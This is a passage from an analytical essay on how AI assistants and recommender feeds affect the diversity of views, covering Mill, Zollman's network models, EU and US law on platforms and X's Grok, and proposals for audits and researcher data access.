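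Experts can also agree on something false or unjust. Matthews's main example of an earlier medium that brought people together is American network television. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the sets in use at dinnertime were tuned to the three networks, which relied on official sources and treated views outside a narrow range as suspect. In 1961, CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorialising" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging racial segregation on buses. Williams accepts that chatbots might reduce epistemic diversity in a similar way.

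Roper objects that AI companies may simply take over newspaper proprietors' former role of deciding what reaches the public, with even less interest in challenging the powerful. Competition between companies would help only if their models had different slants, and in the editing experiments the slants were largely similar.

Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, predicts nearly the opposite, that AI will weaken experts. His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and answered a critic on television by saying he was a doctor and a scientist. A viewer with an AI assistant could ask it about the evidence instead of relying on Raoult's credentials. Both predictions could come true, since people might move towards the published research while deferring less to individual experts.

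### What dissent is good for

John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic argument against relying on consensus. A silenced opinion may be true, or may contain part of the truth that the accepted opinion lacks. Even if it is wholly false, people who never have to answer it hold the correct view as a prejudice, without understanding the reasons for it.

Mill also thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, not just from their own teachers. By that standard, an assistant's balanced paragraph about rent control is a poor substitute for posts by a landlord and a tenant who disagree.

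However, Mill was arguing against silencing people, whereas a feed with room for a hundred posts has to leave out nearly everything. His argument doesn't determine how much space a claim should get once people have answered it many times. Mill expected the number of disputed doctrines to shrink as knowledge grew, and thought this was good, although he regretted losing the debates. An assistant could therefore state a well-supported fact plainly and still be consistent with much of his argument, as long as the objections were easy to find.

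A more recent argument is that groups can agree too early. *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) simulates scientists choosing between two options, such as an established treatment and a new one that is slightly better. Each scientist tries whichever option looks better, then learns from their own results and those of their contacts. If early bad luck makes the new option look worse to everyone, they all stop testing it and get no new evidence that could correct the mistake. Under some conditions, a community is therefore more reliable when its members see fewer of each other's results, though it takes longer to agree.

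Suppose a new type of rent cap works slightly better than the old one, but a single city's trial has a 30% chance of making it look worse. If five cities rely on the first city's trial, there is a 30% chance that all of them drop the new cap. If each city runs its own trial before hearing about the others, the chance that all five drop it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. However, one or two cities, on average, will wrongly drop the new cap until they compare results. An AI assistant that presented the first trial to every city as the state of the evidence would remove the protection that separate trials provide.

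Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, showed that Zollman's result depends heavily on the numbers in the model and appears mainly when the problem is hard, for example because the options are almost equally good and each trial yields little information. They call reducing connections "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. Supporters can reply that the principle is broader than this model. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving a team's solutions work by keeping several options open while the team decides.

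Wu and O'Connor (2023) point out in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that mechanisms that preserve diversity can also do harm by delaying agreement on a successful theory. Similarly, a 2010 paper by Zollman, quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, concluded that limiting what people learn from each other or giving them extreme starting beliefs can preserve useful diversity, but doing both preserves disagreement for too long. An echo chamber of committed partisans has both features. These models therefore support variety among those gathering evidence, such as researchers or cities, much more than they support keeping every old claim in circulation.

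A third argument concerns people the majority tends to ignore. In *The Epistemology of Resistance* (2013), the philosopher José Medina uses the term "epistemic friction" for the resistance people meet in a perspective unlike their own, which can make them notice what they have overlooked. An assistant's polished summary may remove that friction. If a tenant describes carrying her children's beds down the stairs on the day of her eviction, and an assistant summarises this as "some tenants report housing instability", readers learn her position but have little reason to rethink their own.

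Abiri and Towfigh (2026), in *Epistemic Subordination*, trace this problem to how companies build models. Training text comes mostly from the majority, so the majority's way of thinking becomes the default. They argue that minority ways of thinking are in the training data but the majority's prevails in the answers, and that few minority communities could afford to train a large model of their own. They also consider the default irreversible, because training compresses the text into billions of numbers that nobody can take apart or trace back to their sources. They add that alignment changes a model's answers but not its underlying knowledge.

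The default may be reversible. In the study by Wright and colleagues, retrieval made models' answers more varied, and newer models gave more varied answers than older ones. Developers can also adapt small models to a community's own text. Friction isn't always useful, since the angriest posts in an engagement-ranked feed produce plenty of it and most readers probably learn little from them.

### Which diversity does democracy need?

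Even people who agree that diversity matters may want different feeds. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders* (2019), the legal scholar Natali Helberger considers what a recommender system should do under several theories of democracy. The table applies these theories to the earlier example of a city where 80% of people support rent control and 20% oppose it. The theories don't specify exact numbers, so the feeds are illustrations.

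| Theory | Main purpose of a feed | Ten posts for a supporter of rent control |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Serve each person's own interests and choices | Whatever she prefers, perhaps ten posts in favour |
| Participatory | Help people play an active part as citizens | Eight in favour and two against, with details of how to vote |
| Deliberative | Help people weigh competing arguments | Five in favour and five against, all in a calm tone |
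| Critical | Draw attention to people whom the powerful ignore | Several by people who seldom get a hearing, such as subtenants, even if they are angry |

A feed can meet one of these standards and fail another. Ranking hostile posts lower, as Piccardi and colleagues did, suits the deliberative theory, but it could conflict with the critical theory if software can't distinguish furious protest from partisan abuse. In *Recommenders with a Mission* (2021), Helberger and several computer scientists turned the theories into measurements, such as how much the news recommended to one user differs from the news recommended to another. A large difference can be fine under the liberal theory, because people have different interests, but it is a problem under the deliberative theory, because people can't debate an issue that only some of them have heard of.

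Abiri and Towfigh cite *Centro Europa 7 v. Italy* (2012), in which the European Court of Human Rights took a position close to the participatory standard. It said that democracy requires programming that reflects, as far as possible, the variety of opinions in society. But the case was about television, where a regulator can look at a channel's schedule. On a social platform, every user sees a different feed, and a law that merely demanded "diversity" would leave a regulator or the platform to choose which theory to apply.

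### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some criteria matter more than others (Article 27). Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X and LinkedIn, have stricter duties. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling (Article 38). They must also assess, at least once a year, the risks their services pose to civic discourse, elections and freedom of expression, and they must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks (Articles 34 and 35).

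A feed without profiling isn't necessarily varied. On X, Democrats' chronological feeds contained very few conservative posts in 2023, because users had chosen whom to follow. Most people also keep the default feed, so the duty to assess risks probably matters more for diversity than the duty to offer a feed without profiling.

The EU's AI Act covers the models themselves. Providers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them, give information to developers who build on them, and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose a "systemic risk", so their providers must also evaluate them, reduce such risks and report serious incidents.

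Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that neither law clearly covers the slant they found in edited and explained posts. They point out that a slanted edit needn't be illegal or false, and that nobody has yet shown such edits harm civic discourse. A court might therefore decide the edits aren't a systemic risk under the DSA.

The outcome is uncertain, but the DSA's wording is broader than this argument suggests. Article 34 covers "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse", whether or not the content is false. It also applies to a service's algorithmic systems generally, not only its feed. In the experiments, one model turned a fifth of posts against gun control into posts in favour. A company whose editing tool did this could surely foresee an effect. The duties about recommender systems fit such a tool less well, because the DSA defines recommender systems as those that suggest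 information or determine its order or prominence. The table gives the most natural reading of each duty.

| Duty under the DSA | Does it apply to a ranked feed? | Does it apply to AI edits and explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the main ranking criteria | Yes | Probably not |
| Offer a version without profiling | Yes | Probably not |
| Assess and reduce risks to civic discourse | Yes | Arguably yes |
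| Pay for an independent audit each year | Yes | Yes, if the risk duties apply |
| Give approved researchers data on systemic risks | Yes | Yes, if the slant could be such a risk |

On this reading, Article 27 would not have forced X to publish the guideline that slanted Grok's explanations of posts about abortion. The risk duties might have required X to test the feature, but they set no limit on how much slant is acceptable. X could acknowledge a slant, call its effect on civic discourse small and do little about it. The Commission would then have to show that this response was unreasonable.

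Tsirtsis and colleagues have a stronger argument when they turn to the AI Act, although they wrongly say it isn't yet in force. It entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole, which seems broad enough to cover slant. But the risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Small open models also slanted people's posts, so a company could argue that slant doesn't meet this condition.

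Other parts of the AI Act also fit poorly. Its strict rules for systems intended to influence elections don't cover a tool intended for polishing posts. Organisations must label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. This requirement wouldn't cover Maria, because the Act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Labels might not help much anyway, since warnings did not stop slanted suggestions from shifting writers' opinions.

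Abiri and Towfigh think the law intervenes at the wrong stage. They argue that laws on discrimination, minority cultures and pluralism all deal with what a system does, while the problem arises in training. They want the law to regulate training data, alignment methods and model design. The AI Act does cover training, but mostly by requiring documentation. For example, a published summary of the training data could show that a model learned very little from Swahili text, but publishing it would not oblige the company to add more.

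### The European cases against X

The European Commission opened proceedings against X under the DSA in December 2023. In January 2025, it asked the company for internal documents about its recommender system and ordered it to preserve records of future changes. In December 2025, it issued the first fine, of €120 million, because X had misled users with its blue checkmarks, run an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these breaches concerned the range of views in people's feeds.

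In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender system to cover the switch to Grok-based ranking. It also opened a new investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform. The announcement focused on illegal content, especially sexualised images of real people, rather than on political slant.

That order of priorities is understandable. When an assistant produces an illegal image, regulators can point to the rule it breaks. To act against a slant in explanations of abortion posts, the Commission would have to decide how large a slant harms civic discourse and what baseline to measure it against, then defend that decision against accusations of political censorship. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that enforcement would be effective even if the duties clearly applied, because American technology companies oppose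 EU rules.

### What American law allows

The US government has more freedom to choose what it buys than to tell private companies what to publish. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Companies can meet part of the requirement by disclosing the model's standing instructions, specifications or evaluation results.

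The order doesn't apply to Grok's replies on X or to any other consumer product. It could still affect them if a company found it too much trouble to maintain separate models for the government and everyone else.

A law requiring balanced feeds would face a much bigger obstacle in the First Amendment. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts. But the majority said that a platform's choices about what to include in a feed, and in what order, can be protected expression, like a newspaper editor's. It also said that a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". The Court had already struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply to newspapers' criticism, in *Miami Herald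 v. Tornillo* (1974).

The majority in *Moody* said its ruling did not cover feeds whose algorithms respond solely to users' behaviour, without regard to any content standards. This matters for X, which says its ranking model contains no hand-engineered features and learns from what users do. That description may help X look neutral, but it weakens the claim that the ranking expresses the company's views. X could reply that it chooses the weights and filters out some content, and that both are judgements about what people should see.

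A guideline for an AI assistant, such as "challenging mainstream narratives", looks like an editorial decision, so a law that banned it would probably face a strong First Amendment challenge. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects the assistant's answers, which nobody at the company wrote or read. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, a federal judge declined at an early stage to rule that the chatbot's output was speech.

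### Who would define diversity?

Even if a government had the power to require varied perspectives, someone would have to decide which perspectives counted, and the people in office would have an interest in the answer. For example, the executive order on neutrality defines neutrality partly by naming diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of the "ideological dogmas" that models should not favour. Many Americans would regard that choice as partisan, and a different president could replace it with another.

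The fairness doctrine, a US federal policy from 1949 to 1987, was meant to add viewpoints to broadcasting but could also remove some. It required radio and television stations to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969, largely because there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. In *The Good Guys, the Bad Guys and the First Amendment* (1976), Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News, described how Democratic operatives in the 1960s used complaints under the doctrine to put pressure on right-wing radio stations. Answering complaints was expensive, and a small station could avoid the expense by dropping political programmes.

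A state can require both variety and conformity, as China does. Its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to uphold "mainstream" values. In November 2024, its internet regulator launched a campaign against "information cocoons", a Chinese term for filter bubbles, and told platforms to recommend more diverse content. A feed could meet both demands by covering many subjects while leaving out any criticism of the Communist Party.

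Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes a hopeful future and a frightening one. In the hopeful future, citizens use AI to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their past statements. The frightening one resembles George Orwell's *1984*, in which the state watches people through their own screens. A government that could adjust what assistants say about its critics would have an obvious reason to prevent citizens from checking politicians' claims this way.

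Private control of platforms also carries risks. X's owner can change the platform's ranking or Grok's instructions without approval from a court or voters, even in the week before an election. A diversity requirement would give officials some of that power, while rules about disclosure and access make it harder for owners or officials to use it unnoticed.

Some rules are narrower and don't prescribe a mix of views. Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, in force since 2020, forbids influential online intermediaries from discriminating against journalistic content without good reason. This can protect a small newspaper from unfair demotion without requiring a platform to show equal numbers of posts for and against rent control. But it protects journalists rather than ordinary users, so Maria couldn't rely on it if her post disappeared from view.

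### Audits and access to data

Findlay (2026), in *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?*, argues that outsiders should audit what each model "knows" before machines' answers about what is true go unchallenged. A platform could audit an embedded assistant fairly simply by applying Tsirtsis and colleagues' test to its own editing tool and publishing the average slant for each issue. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.15 on the scale from 0 to 1, about 440 posts per issue would give an 80% chance of detecting an average slant of 0.02. The platform could repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

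The auditors would still need a standard to compare the results with. For an editing tool, the writer's own draft is an obvious one. An explanation of a post has no such draft, so the auditors might compare it with the balance of evidence, the balance of public opinion or the way people's views change after deliberation, as Hewitt and colleagues propose. Publishing several of these comparisons would show readers how much the verdict depends on the standard, and no official would have to choose one.

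The DSA's annual audits are a start, but platforms choose and pay the auditors, who mostly check whether the company has met its legal duties. An auditor could confirm that X had carried out a risk assessment without running any experiment on X's feed. Independent researchers are more likely to look for effects that the company may not want to find.

Since October 2025, researchers studying systemic risks in the EU have been able to request a large platform's internal data through national regulators. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect personal data. Their requests could provide the drafts, published edits and viewing records that would show whether slants spread through a network. Voluntary cooperation, however, has declined. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite a report that every platform has withdrawn from a commitment in the EU's code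 on disinformation to fund an independent body that would help researchers obtain data.

In the United States, even disclosure rules can conflict with the First Amendment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court sided with X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the law forced companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A law that required platforms to disclose plain facts, such as the text of an assistant's instructions or how many people saw its replies, would probably have a better chance of surviving a legal challenge.

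Congress could also protect researchers who collect data themselves with users' consent, which would not require platforms to change any posts. Browser extensions already let researchers test new rankings on X without the company's help, but researchers who gather data from platforms risk being sued. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after the group used the platform's data to report on hateful posts, and a federal judge dismissed the case the following year.

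Auditors need access to the product that people use. The abortion audit and Convovo's election test both used developer interfaces, which can behave differently from the public products. A company could also, deliberately or not, tune its assistant to a published set of test questions. Auditors could guard against this by keeping some of their questions secret and by drawing a random sample of answers the assistant has already given users, with names and private details removed.
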